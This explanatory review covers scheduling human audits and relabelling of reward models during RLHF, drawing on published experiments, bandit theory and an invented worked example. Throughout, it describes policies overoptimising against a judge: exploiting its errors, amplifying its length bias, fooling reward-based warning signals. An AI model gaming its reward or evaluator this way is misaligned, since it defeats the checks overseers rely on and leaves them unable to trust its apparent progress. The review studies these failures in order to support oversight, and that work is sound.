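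The fourth round labelled outputs from policies much further from the starting point. Nearly half of its labels compared two summaries from the same policy, and the two policies that supplied most of these pairs had moved 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The final policies, trained against the fourth round's reward models, moved 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. Those reward models had therefore been trained on outputs from policies about as far from the starting point as the final ones. But those earlier policies were trained against the previous reward models, and the final policies may have moved in a different direction. In a round-based schedule, the last policy always trains against a judge that wasn't trained on its outputs.

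Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. They report no tests of a different number or spacing of labelling rounds, but think a simpler approach would probably have given similar results.

In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from the same baseline model and human-written ones, to check whether the labellers' standards were changing. The preference rate stayed about constant. A team that repeats such a fixed comparison in every audit can better tell whether the judge has become less accurate or the annotators have become stricter.

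"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" reports that summaries became harder to compare as the policy improved. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons, to about 65%, for the weakest labellers on pairs of varied summaries from one trained policy. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. So a late audit may need more labels than an early one to reach the same precision.

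### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a calendar-based schedule at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two responses at every turn. Roughly once a week, the researchers updated the reward models and policies with the new labels and gave the crowdworkers the new policies to talk to. The crowdworkers first compared responses from the initial models, then responses that an early reward model had filtered, and finally responses from the weekly policies.

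Developers who kept collecting labels during training did so mainly to get better data, especially comparisons between high-quality answers, which early models rarely wrote. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that a reward model (the judge) trained on an initial policy's outputs has seen few answers that deserve a high score, so its scores become less reliable as the policy improves.

Bai and colleagues saw a related problem when they split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored its outputs with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. A team could use such a split to help decide when to collect labels, but it could miss mistakes that both models share because they learned from the same kind of data.

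Crowdworkers rated the models trained with weekly updates significantly higher. Those models also had more data, so Bai and colleagues ran a further comparison with the amount of data held fixed. They are among the few who have tested continued label collection in a published run, rather than only reporting it.

*Llama 2* (2023) also reports weekly collection, with 14 batches totalling over a million comparisons, an average of more than 70,000 a week. The batches generally grew, whereas Christiano and Ziegler used falling rates. Meta attributes this to hiring more annotators and to their becoming faster with practice, so the growth is weak evidence of how many labels a judge needs late in training.

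According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta started with 1.5 million comparisons from open-source datasets and kept them in the training data as it added new labels. If every comparison counted equally, an average weekly batch of new labels would have made up less than 5% of the data at first, and all 14 batches together about 40% at the end.

As at OpenAI, the comparisons became harder. Annotators called a much larger share of pairs nearly equal, because the newer models produced two good answers. A team that audits a judge on such pairs should expect it to agree with people less often, even if the judge hasn't changed.

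*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six training rounds, each with new preference labels and answers sampled from the latest models. Meta trained the reward model on all available preference data, but trained the policy with DPO on only the latest batches. The description of the rounds does not give the interval between them or compare six rounds with any other number.

These papers show that developers collected labels repeatedly, but they give little basis for choosing an interval. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that outside researchers lack full access to the data and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that periodic collection helps more as the interval shrinks, but that shorter intervals require more retraining. The accounts of Anthropic's and Meta's training date from 2022 to 2024, so they can't show what either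 company does now.

### Human checks when a product changes version

The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent case in which the judge itself is checked. The system uses language models to recommend products in Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. The models infer a user's interests, predict what the user might want and write a short explanation for each recommendation. An AI judge, fine-tuned on human verdicts, helps select the outputs that the models learn from in later rounds. The judge filters data for supervised training rather than supplying a reward for reinforcement learning, so the models are probably under less pressure to exploit its mistakes.

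The developers expect the judge to become outdated for reasons mostly unrelated to training. Shoppers' habits change, new kinds of product appear, and the company revises what counts as a good recommendation. Their procedure at each major version update is:

1. Have experts label recent outputs.
2. Compare the judge's verdicts with theirs.
3. If the judge has become substantially less accurate, fine-tune it on the new labels.

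The judge's retraining set favours recent labels for common verdicts and keeps older labels for rare ones. This stops the judge from defaulting to the most common verdict, but the older labels may reflect outdated standards.

The one published comparison with experts shows why such checks matter. After fine-tuning, the judge agreed with experts on 77% of the interest profiles, 93% of the predicted products and 90% of the explanations. Its accuracy, precision and recall on the profiles imply that it accepted about 39% of those that experts rejected, down from 88% before fine-tuning. Experts would still have rejected about one in five of the profiles that passed the filter.

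The *RecGPT Technical Report* doesn't publish a schedule. It doesn't specify the interval between major versions, how many outputs experts should label or what counts as "substantial" degradation. Linking checks to version updates is easy to organise and catches changes a new version introduces, but shoppers' habits and products can also change between updates, when no check is due.

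## Experiments on how often new labels are needed

A few groups have compared labelling schedules directly, using a reward model in place of human labellers. Collecting labels on the policy's newer outputs clearly worked better than collecting them all at the start. In the one study that compared successive rounds, the gains had mostly levelled off after three rounds. But none of these groups varied only the labelling interval while keeping the total number of labels fixed, so the evidence for relabelling is much stronger than for any particular interval.

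### Four rounds of labelling and retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a policy of 410 million parameters to follow general instructions. Their judges were reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a reward model of 7 billion parameters supplied the gold labels. Each round had three steps:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
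2. A new judge learns from the labels, always starting from the same small language model.
3. PPO trains the policy against this judge for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

After a single round, the policy overoptimised so badly that its gold score collapsed to below zero once its KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies kept a positive gold score even at that distance. Each round also raised the gold score at a given KL divergence and brought the judge's scores closer to the gold model's. Wolf and colleagues plot these gains and describe them as levelling off after three rounds for most of their methods.

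The evidence for that levelling off comes from only one further round, because the experiment stopped at four. The label counts may also explain part of it. Each round adds 1,000 new labels, so the second round doubles the total, the third increases it by half and the fourth by only a third. Gains might continue for longer with larger judges or label batches that grow each round.

Keeping all the earlier labels helped a great deal. In the fourth round, a judge trained on all 4,000 labels did better than one trained on only the newest 1,000 or on a 1,000-label sample drawn equally from every round. The advantage was clearest for policies between 50 and 200 nats from the start. The methods had already ranked in the same order in the second round.

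Keeping the labels from every round gives the judge both more labels and more recent ones, so comparing 4,000 labels with 1,000 mixes the two effects. The fourth-round judges with 1,000 labels help separate them. They had no more training data than the first-round judge, yet policies trained against them didn't collapse, so it matters which outputs the labels cover. But Wolf and colleagues didn't train a judge on 4,000 labels of the initial policy's outputs, so their results don't show how much collecting labels over four rounds helped compared with collecting them all at the start.

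Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, whatever the design. The researchers measured it by rescaling the judge's scores and the gold scores to the same mean and variance, then comparing the two distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the distributions are identical. In every round, the discrepancy fell as the policy approached the kind of outputs the judge had trained on, then rose as the policy moved past them. The rise was fastest in the first round. This measure can miss errors because it compares the distributions of scores rather than the two scores for each output. A judge that ranked every output in reverse order could have a discrepancy of zero if the scores were distributed symmetrically.

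### Where each round starts

In the best-performing setup, the policy went back to its original parameters at the start of every round and trained afresh against the improved judge. Wolf and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One continued from the policy that the previous round had produced. The other started from a mixture,

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained policy,

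where the formula applies to the models' parameters and η sets how much of the last round's training to keep.

Continuing from the last policy did worst. Those policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. When the policy started fresh each round, with labels chosen the same way, it improved every time. The continued policies' outputs had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning few different outputs to compare. The mixture improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most didn't recover. It did better with the larger judge, and Wolf and colleagues think it might catch up with fresh starts after more rounds.

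The study's most useful result for timing human labels is probably that new labels can repair a judge without necessarily repairing a policy that has already learned from the faulty one. If a team restarts its policy after each round, discovering a problem late wastes only computing time. Without restarts, the team would need to catch the problem early or keep a checkpoint from before it began.

Combining old judges was less useful than combining old labels. Averaging the scores or the parameters of the judges from all rounds worked about as well as using the newest judge alone. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as keeping all the labels by the fourth round, but both methods require running every judge on every output.

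### Labelling once, periodically or continuously

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from a team at Google DeepMind, compares schedules on a much larger scale. The policy and the judge were both built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In place of human labellers, the experiments used a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model scored both answers, converted the scores into a probability that one was better using the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the winner at random according to that probability. Training used 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, with one label per prompt.

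| Method | When new labels reach the judge | Pair that gets the label | Training of the judge and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once ("offline") | After all labels are in | Two random answers from the initial policy | Once, from the starting models |
| Periodic | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels) | Two random answers from the latest policy | From the starting models each time, on all labels so far |
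| Continuous ("online") | Every batch (64 labels) | Two random answers out of 16 from the current policy | Small updates to the existing models |
| Continuous with exploration | Every batch (64 labels) | The two answers out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain | Small updates to the existing models |

The exploration method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, and each separately predicts the better response in each pair. The method selects the pair where their predictions vary most for labeling. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" against "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive" against "Positive sentiment".

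Continuous labelling with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that one-off labelling reached with 200,000. The paper measured this tenfold saving for the full method, not for continuous labelling alone. The periodic and continuous schedules also did much better than labelling once, but the paper doesn't report how many labels they saved.

The tenfold figure also can't apply to periodic labelling. At 20,000 labels, the periodic schedule hasn't finished its first period of 25,600, so it is still identical to labelling once.

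A much larger figure, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The team fitted each method's win rate with the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted. Reading off the saving means extending the one-off curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, which is 5,000 times as far as the data go. The result depends heavily on b. For the saving to grow from 10 to 1,000 between 20,000 and a million labels, the exponent for the new method has to be about 2.2 times the exponent for labelling once. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold.

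#### What the frequency itself contributed

Comparing periodic with one-off labelling is this experiment's cleanest test of repeated labelling, because both methods use the same training procedure and label random pairs. Comparing the two continuous methods mostly shows the effect of exploration. Moving from periodic to continuous labelling changes the interval, but the continuous methods also keep updating the same models instead of restarting, and they train the policy on the judge's highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of 16. Any of these changes could explain a better win rate.

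Earlier continuous methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even though fresh labels arrived with every batch. The team fixed this by adding a small constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for both answers in a pair. Normally, an answer that the judge gives a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. With a constant of 0.05, the signals would be 0.25 and −0.15.

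The paper doesn't explain why the earlier methods collapsed. Changing the policy's update rule fixed the problem, so the cause may have been unstable training rather than an outdated judge. Either way, a steady supply of current labels wasn't enough to prevent the collapse.

#### Whether a shorter period is always better

The experiment includes only one period, 400 batches, so it doesn't test the paper's claim that periodic labelling helps more as the period shrinks. The paper cites Bai and colleagues for the general benefit of periodic updates, but they used a weekly schedule and didn't compare different intervals either.

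The claim is plausible because, with shorter periods, the judge trains on outputs closer to the ones it will score next. But the amount of training rises quickly if every update retrains the reward model from scratch on all labels so far. Suppose a run has 3,200 batches in eight periods. The reward model trains on 400 batches of labels, then 800, and so on up to 3,200, for a total of 14,400, or 4.5 times the work of training once. Halving the period raises the total to 27,200 batches, and retraining after every batch raises it to more than five million. The team therefore switched to small updates, so frequency and method changed together.

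By contrast, Ackermann and colleagues got worse results from shorter intervals, but they reused old labels and reset part of the training each time.

### New outputs with an unchanged judge

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) tested repeated rounds of training without any new labels for the judge. The project couldn't afford human labellers, so it trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on public preference data and froze it. In each of three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and DPO trained the policy on all the pairs collected so far.

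| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (% wins) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| DPO in three rounds | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

Three rounds did better than one-off DPO on all three chat benchmarks, but the experiment did not compare three rounds with two or six. An AI evaluator scores each benchmark, and the scores depend heavily on its settings. A different configuration of the AlpacaEval evaluator gave the final model 37.2 instead of 31.3, a difference of nearly six points, while the gain over one-off DPO was nine points.

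The judge learned nothing new, so the gain must come from training on the policy's own recent answers. Part of the benefit that studies report from more frequent rounds may therefore have little to do with the judge's accuracy.

Repeated rounds can also magnify a frozen judge's mistakes. This judge's scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with answer length, against 0.19 for another reward model the project tried. Even so, the project found that repeated rounds amplified the bias, and the policy's answers became much longer than before training. Subtracting a small length penalty from the judge's scores cut the average answer length on Arena-Hard from 656 to 382. The AlpacaEval result then rose to 38.1, while the Arena-Hard result fell to 22.1. Someone checking the judge before training could easily have overlooked such a small correlation.

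Unlike Wolf and colleagues, the project continued from the previous round's policy and used the original policy only as the reference for the KL penalty. This halved training time with no observed loss of quality. The two results may not conflict, since DPO on accumulated pairs puts a different kind of pressure on the judge than thousands of PPO steps do, and Wolf's policies had already overoptimised when training continued.

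### How few rounds can be enough in theory

Theorists have studied a related question in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. In the batched version, the learner sees results only at the end of each batch, so it has to plan each batch in advance.

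*Batched bandit problems* (2015) proves that, with two options and T choices, about log₂(ln T) batches are enough to keep the regret proportional to √T, the best possible rate in the worst case. That is about four batches for a million choices. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to more than two options, up to logarithmic factors, and proves that choosing the batch sizes as the results come in doesn't reduce the number of batches needed.

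This is because later batches can be much larger than earlier ones. After n results, the learner can't reliably detect differences in reward smaller than about 1/√n. If the next batch has m choices, the learner may lose about m/√n by favouring the wrong option. Setting m = √(T × n) keeps this loss near √T.

In a run of a million choices with a first batch of 1,000, the next three batches contain about 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 choices, and a fifth covers the rest. The learner updates after 0.1%, 3%, 21% and 63% of the run. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) uses the same sequence of sizes, apart from its first few batches, for problems where the reward is a linear function of known features.

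The number of batches needed depends on the regret they have to match. When one option is clearly better than the rest, a learner that updates after every choice has regret that grows only with ln T, far slower than √T. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose regret bound with B batches is T^(1/B) times as large. For T = 1 million choices, this factor is 100 with three batches, about 7 with seven and 2.7 with fourteen. Nearly matching continuous updating on such a problem therefore takes a number of batches proportional to ln T, rather than three or four.

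*The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds a sharp threshold at about log log T batches, where T is the number of choices, when the learner doesn't know in advance how clearly the best option stands out. Above the threshold, the learner does nearly as well as if it had known, but "nearly" allows its loss to be larger by a factor of up to (log log T)⁵ × log T. With natural logarithms and a million choices, that factor is about 1,700. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

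Rewards that follow a neural network need more batches. *Batched Neural Bandits* (2021) needs a number of batches proportional to the effective dimension, which measures how complicated the reward is, times a logarithm of T. If the effective dimension were 100 and the logarithm 14, that would be about 1,400 batches. The paper also cites a lower bound on the number of batches for linear bandits that grows with the dimension, which seems to contradict the small number in *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits*. The results probably differ because the options in *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* stay the same throughout, while in the neural setting new options appear at every choice, as they do when a policy gets new prompts.

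#### Policy switches and deployments

Other theorists count how often the learner changes its policy, even if it sees every result immediately. *Batched bandit problems* shows that about log log T switches are enough to keep the √T rate. Deployment-efficient reinforcement learning similarly limits the number of different policies that a learner uses to collect data in problems with many steps.

The closest result for preference training is a theorem in *RLHF Workflow*, taken from earlier work on iterative preference learning. If the reward is a linear function of d known features, then, ignoring logarithms, about d rounds of d/ε² labels each are enough for some round's policy to come within ε of the best policy, meaning the one that maximises the true reward minus a KL penalty. Under this bound, halving ε takes four times as many labels per round but no more rounds.

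In principle, this supports a modest number of large labelling rounds. But nobody knows a sensible value of d for a language model's reward, and if d is in the thousands, the bound on the number of rounds is too.

### Where training against a judge breaks the assumptions

When a policy trains against a judge, nearly all of its outputs get only the judge's score, whereas every choice in a bandit problem eventually returns its own reward. In the continuous method of *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the policy writes 32 answers for every simulated human label. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, no number of unlabelled answers will correct the judge.

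PPO also changes the policy thousands of times between labelling rounds, using a judge that may be wrong, whereas the theory keeps the learner's plan fixed during a batch and counts how often the plan changes. The theory can therefore inform estimates of how many rounds a team needs if it labels the outputs of a fixed policy, updates, and repeats, but not of how long a policy can safely train against a frozen judge between rounds.

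Bandit methods rule out an option only when the evidence against it is strong, and keep trying the others. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes high-scoring outputs more common straight away, so the next round of labels covers a narrower range of outputs. The theorem in *RLHF Workflow* requires deliberate exploration where the reward is uncertain, but in practice the project instead paired the answers that the frozen judge scored best and worst.

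The theory also assumes that the rewards stay the same and, in most cases, that the reward function has a known form. In practice, annotators' standards can drift, developers change their prompts, and a reward model may not be able to represent human preferences exactly. Small rounds of new labels could help with some of these problems, but the log log T results don't cover them.

Wolf and colleagues consider performative prediction, a theory closer to this problem, in which a model's predictions change the data it will later see. A judge is stable in this sense if training a policy against it and then retraining the judge on the new outputs gives the same judge again. Repeated retraining settles on a stable judge at a steady rate if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl) and a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's outputs.

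The last condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward can lead PPO to a very different policy. Large neural networks also don't have strongly convex losses. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so repeated retraining may still settle, but we can't use the theory to predict how many rounds that would take. Four rounds in one experiment are too few to show that retraining settles.

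### Why the results don't convert into one interval

The table shows what "a round" means in each experiment.

| Experiment | New labels per round | Policy training between rounds | Labeller | What the new labels change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 1,000 | 6,000 PPO steps | 7B reward model | The judge |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, periodic | 25,600 | A complete training run from the start | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The judge and the policy |
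| *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, continuous | 64 | One small update | Same | The judge and the policy |
| *RLHF Workflow* | 20,000 | Two passes of DPO over all pairs so far | Frozen 8B reward model | The policy only |

The experiments are hard to compare by number of rounds, because three rounds mean 3,000 labels in one and nearly 77,000 in another. Singhal and colleagues, whose reward model kept its accuracy on artificial tasks, relabelled after every 32 to 1,280 pairs, while Anthropic and Meta counted in weeks. Update steps are no better as a unit, since one step covers 64 solutions in Wang's runs and 2,048 sampled answers in the continuous method.

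A KL divergence threshold from one experiment doesn't carry over to another either. One of Wang's judges began to fail after as little as 5 nats, while the gold score of Wolf's first-round policies collapsed at around 200. A team that audited every 5 nats would have checked the judge about 40 times before that collapse. KL adds up over the words of a response, so a long answer can have a large divergence even if each word has changed only a little. The experiments also differ in the size of the judge, the strength of the KL penalty and the definition of failure, since a judge can accept many more wrong answers well before the average gold score falls.

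#### Labellers that cost nothing

Simulated labels arrive immediately, so updating a judge after every 64 of them is easy. These experiments avoid the pauses and drifting standards that Ziegler and colleagues faced with human labelers.

The experiments also use many gold scores that are not counted as labels. Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. That is 40,000 gold scores per round, or 40 for each label that trained the judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* saved the policy every 160 batches for both one-time and periodic labelling, and kept the version with the best win rate on 1,000 test prompts. Over 200,000 labels, that takes about 20,000 simulated comparisons, as many as the label budget in the headline result. With real people, this checking would be part of the budget, so the published curves show how well a schedule works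 when frequent checks don't count toward the label budget.

In both studies, the gold model that supplies the labels also measures the results. A policy that learned to exploit the gold model's weaknesses would therefore appear to improve, as happened with the refusals that Liu and colleagues found.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports less clear-cut results from a production chat system, whose developers add a new batch of preference data and train a new reward model in each iteration. Reward models correctly predicted about 55–60% of the preferences in later batches of fixed conversations, but only 50–55% for interactive chats. Guessing would get 50%. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch, while accuracy on earlier batches stayed stable or improved slightly.

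These low figures may mean that a judge goes out of date within one batch, but they may also have other causes. People may disagree about chat, the pairs may be very close, and the judge, which did little better than guessing on new chats, may never have been accurate on them. A fair estimate of how fast the judge decayed would require its accuracy on unseen pairs from its own period as well as from later ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that real preferences are as easy to keep up with as a simulated labeller's.

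#### Retraining and measuring

All of these experiments use new labels to train the judge or the policy, so the value of a round depends on how much the model learns from it, which falls as labels accumulate. Audits don't lose value in the same way. A judge trained on 4,000 labels may gain little from another 1,000, but its error rate on the current policy can still be unknown. The flattening after three rounds may be a reason to stop retraining, but it doesn't remove the need for audits.

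An audit needs only about a hundred labels to catch a collapse and does not change the training run, so it may be reasonable to audit at intervals that would be too short for retraining.

To set an audit interval, a team needs to know how quickly a frozen judge's error rate rises between retrainings. Wolf and colleagues' discrepancy curves come closest to showing this. In every round, including the fourth, the gap between the judge's scores and the gold model's widened again once the policy moved beyond the outputs the judge was trained on.

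## Setting a schedule under a fixed labelling budget

No published interval transfers from one training run to another, so a team has to work out its own from the cost of an audit and the harm done by a stale estimate. If the judge gets worse gradually, a one-line formula gives a good interval. If its accuracy can collapse, the team also needs a way to detect a collapse between audits, which leaves fewer labels for repairs.

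### The price of an audit against the price of waiting

Suppose an audit costs c, and the harm per step from using a stale estimate grows by a with every step since the last audit. Both need the same unit, such as the price of one human label. If the team audits every T steps, the harm per step climbs from zero just after an audit to aT just before the next, so it averages aT/2. The audits add c/T per step, which makes the average cost

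c/T + aT/2.

The slope of this expression is −c/T² + a/2. Setting it to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/a).

With c = 200 labels and a = 0.04, the best interval is √10,000, or 100 steps. Audits then use an average of 2 labels per step, and stale estimates do harm equivalent to another 2 labels per step. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval, so an audit is due when the harm since the last one equals the number of labels the next one needs.

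The harm rate a is hard to estimate, but large errors in the estimate add fairly little to the total. An estimate four times too high or too low makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, giving 50 or 200 steps, and raises the total from 4 labels per step to 5, an increase of only 25%.

A fixed budget may not cover as many audits as the formula gives. Over 1,000 steps, audits every 100 steps would take 2,000 labels. A team with 1,000 labels can run only five audits. If the harm rate is constant, the team should space them evenly, because the harm in an interval grows with the square of its length. In this example, two intervals of 200 steps cause harm equivalent to 1,600 labels, while intervals of 100 and 300 steps cause harm equivalent to 2,000. If the harm grows four times as fast early in training, the early intervals should be half as long as the later ones.

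### Why the formula fails in a collapse

Suppose a judge's accuracy stays at 85% for 140 steps and then drops to 65% within the next 20. An audit at step 100 finds no change, so the team estimates *a* as zero, and under the formula it would never audit again. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such jumps, arguing that a policy trained on a flawed reward can switch abruptly to a qualitatively different style of behaviour.

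Engineers face a similar problem with machines whose failures go unnoticed until the next inspection. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* assigns a cost to each check and a loss to each unit of time between a failure and its detection. With regular checks, a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. Suppose a judge has a probability λ of collapsing at each step, and a collapse causes a loss of k per step until it is found. If each check costs c and checks are T steps apart, checking costs and losses together average roughly c/T + λkT/2 per step. This is the earlier formula with a = λk.

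With λ = 1/500 and k = 20, the best interval is again 100 steps, but the losses are spread very differently, with none in most intervals. A collapse does harm equivalent to 1,000 labels on average, and 2,000 if it comes just after an audit. A team training a single model may get the worst case rather than the average.

Few teams will know λ. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule for this situation, which makes the worst case as mild as possible. If the number of audits is fixed, the worst case depends only on the longest gap, so equal gaps are best here too. In *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, the intervals between checks get shorter over time for a class of machines that become more likely to fail as they age. It's unclear whether judges belong in that class, since Wang's judge failed within the first 50 steps, while the refusals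 Liu and colleagues found took hold only after several hundred.

Audits can also miss a collapse. If each audit independently has a 30% chance of missing it, the collapse lasts 0.93T on average instead of 0.5T, and the best interval in the example falls from 100 steps to 73. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* derives exact schedules for checks that take time and sometimes fail.

### Counting in KL instead of steps

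An audit interval measured in steps is only right for one learning rate. If the team halves the rate, a policy moving in a steady direction needs about twice as many steps to reach the same KL divergence, so audits every 100 steps would be about twice as frequent as necessary. If the team doubles the rate, the same audits would be too infrequent.

Some training methods deliberately vary how fast the policy changes. In the main experiments of *LoGRA* (2026), the KL divergence allowed per update falls tenfold over 300 updates, so the first 100 updates are allowed about five times as much in total as the last 100. A labelling interval measured in nats of KL divergence adjusts to this automatically. The team should measure the divergence directly between the current policy and the one whose outputs people last labelled, because the divergences of successive updates don't add up to the total.

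A limit in nats still has to be set separately for each judge and training method, and it does not protect against a collapse that happens within the limit.

### Fixed intervals or triggers

A team can audit at fixed intervals or wait for a warning signal. The closest experimental comparison involves ordinary classifiers, not AI judges. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on seven datasets that change over time, including electricity prices, flight delays and fake reviews. It scored each method by adding its errors to a penalty for retraining. One group of methods retrained whenever a statistical test detected a shift. Another method retrained at a fixed interval chosen from past data. The paper's own method forecast the accuracy of the current and retrained models, and retrained only if it expected a lower total.

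The results for electricity prices show what the signals leave out:

| Method | Retrainings, cheap | Total cost, cheap | Retrainings, expensive | Total cost, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift alarm (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Forecast of costs | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

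The alarm and the fixed interval performed almost equally, and neither took the cost of retraining into account. Across the seven datasets, this alarm beat the fixed interval on six, mostly by small margins, but two other shift detectors at the same level lost to the fixed interval on five. Forecasting did best on six datasets and came second on flight delays. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) also weighs the cost of staleness against the cost of retraining. Its threshold rule retrained far less often when the model's queries didn't shift.

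Warning signals may fail in training against a judge, because the model can learn to fool the judge, whereas nothing in these datasets was learning to fool the classifier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a run in which the reward was still rising at step 1302 while accuracy fell. Only held-out accuracy revealed the problem, so a trigger based on reward would not have prompted an audit. It therefore seems sensible to set a maximum interval between audits, measured in nats, and to let warning signals bring an audit forward but never postpone it.

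### When training outruns the labellers

Training continues while labels are being collected, so if they arrive D steps late, every collapse lasts D steps longer, however often audits run. In the collapse example, a delay of 50 steps adds harm equivalent to 2 labels per step, which is as many labels as the audits use. Faster labelling may therefore be worth paying for.

Labellers may also deliver less than planned. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked for 256 hours of rating in each of ten experiments but had received an average of about 185 after three days, because each experiment had only about 80 active raters.

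A team can allow for the labelling delay by sending outputs to labellers early. Suppose it won't let the policy move more than 5 nats from the last audited version. If the policy moves 0.04 nats per step and labels take 40 steps to arrive, it will move 1.6 nats in that time. With a margin of 0.4 nats for slow labellers, the team should send the outputs at 3 nats. If the labels still aren't back at 5 nats, training pauses. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar pause, based on the number of labels received.

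Below the limit, it is usually better to save a checkpoint and keep training. Pausing loses the waiting time at every audit, while continuing loses it only when the audit finds a problem and the team returns to the checkpoint. After an alarm, a problem is much more likely, so pausing makes more sense.

### One run with 2,000 labels

The following run and its numbers are invented. A policy trains for 600 steps against a frozen judge that accepts or rejects each output, and the team saves a checkpoint every 50 steps.

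Before training, people label 400 outputs from the initial policy and call half of them bad. The judge accepts 90% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones. During training, people label one randomly chosen output per step. These labels go into a CUSUM test for a rise in the judge's false-positive rate from 20% to 40%. The running total rises by 0.69 when the judge accepts a bad output and falls by 0.29 when it rejects one. The alarm threshold is ln(100) = 4.6, at which about one run in six would raise an alarm even if the judge never got worse.

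Labels take ten steps to come back, so at step 200 the team has the labels for steps 151–190. People called 20 of those 40 outputs bad, and the judge had accepted 11 of the 20 and rejected 9. If the total was zero at step 150, it is now 11 × 0.69 − 9 × 0.29 = 5.0, and the alarm goes off.

The team pauses training and buys 300 labels. Of these, 40 are hidden repeats from the calibration set, included to check whether the annotators have become stricter. 36 of the repeats get the same label as before, and two change in each direction, so there is no sign of a large shift.

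The other 260 labels cover new outputs from the current policy, of which people call 140 good and 120 bad. The judge accepts 126 of the good outputs and 66 of the bad ones, a false-positive rate of 55% (95% interval 46% to 64%). The share of outputs the judge accepts has risen from 55% to 74%, but the share that people call good has risen only from 50% to 54%.

The team's next step depends on that false-positive rate, and the cut-offs are a matter of judgement. At around 20%, the team would treat the alarm as false, reset the test and continue. At 30%, it might continue and use the audit to correct its estimates of quality, since the judge would still reject most bad outputs. At 55%, the judge rewards most bad outputs, and correcting the estimates doesn't change what the policy learns, so the team decides to retrain the judge.

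The team also has to decide where to restart the policy. The policies that Wolf and colleagues kept training after overoptimisation never recovered, so continuing from step 200 is risky. The trickle of labels is too small to show exactly when the judge began to fail, so people label 100 outputs from the checkpoint at step 150 and call 48 of them bad. The judge accepts 12 of these 48, or 25%, with an interval from 13% to 37%. The rate may have risen slightly by then, but it is well below 55%. The team restarts from step 150, losing 50 steps of training. If the rate there had also been high, the team would have needed another 100 labels to check step 100.

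To retrain the judge, people label 250 more outputs, mostly ones it accepted at step 200. The team adds all the earlier labels to the training data, since it has already recorded what they showed about the old judge. It then tests the new judge on 200 fresh outputs, half from step 150 and half from step 200. The new judge accepts 10 of the 50 bad outputs from step 150 and 14 of the 50 from step 200, so policy training resumes.

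| Stage | Labels | Labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration before training | 400 | 1,600 |
| Trickle, steps 1–200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Audit after the alarm | 300 | 1,100 |
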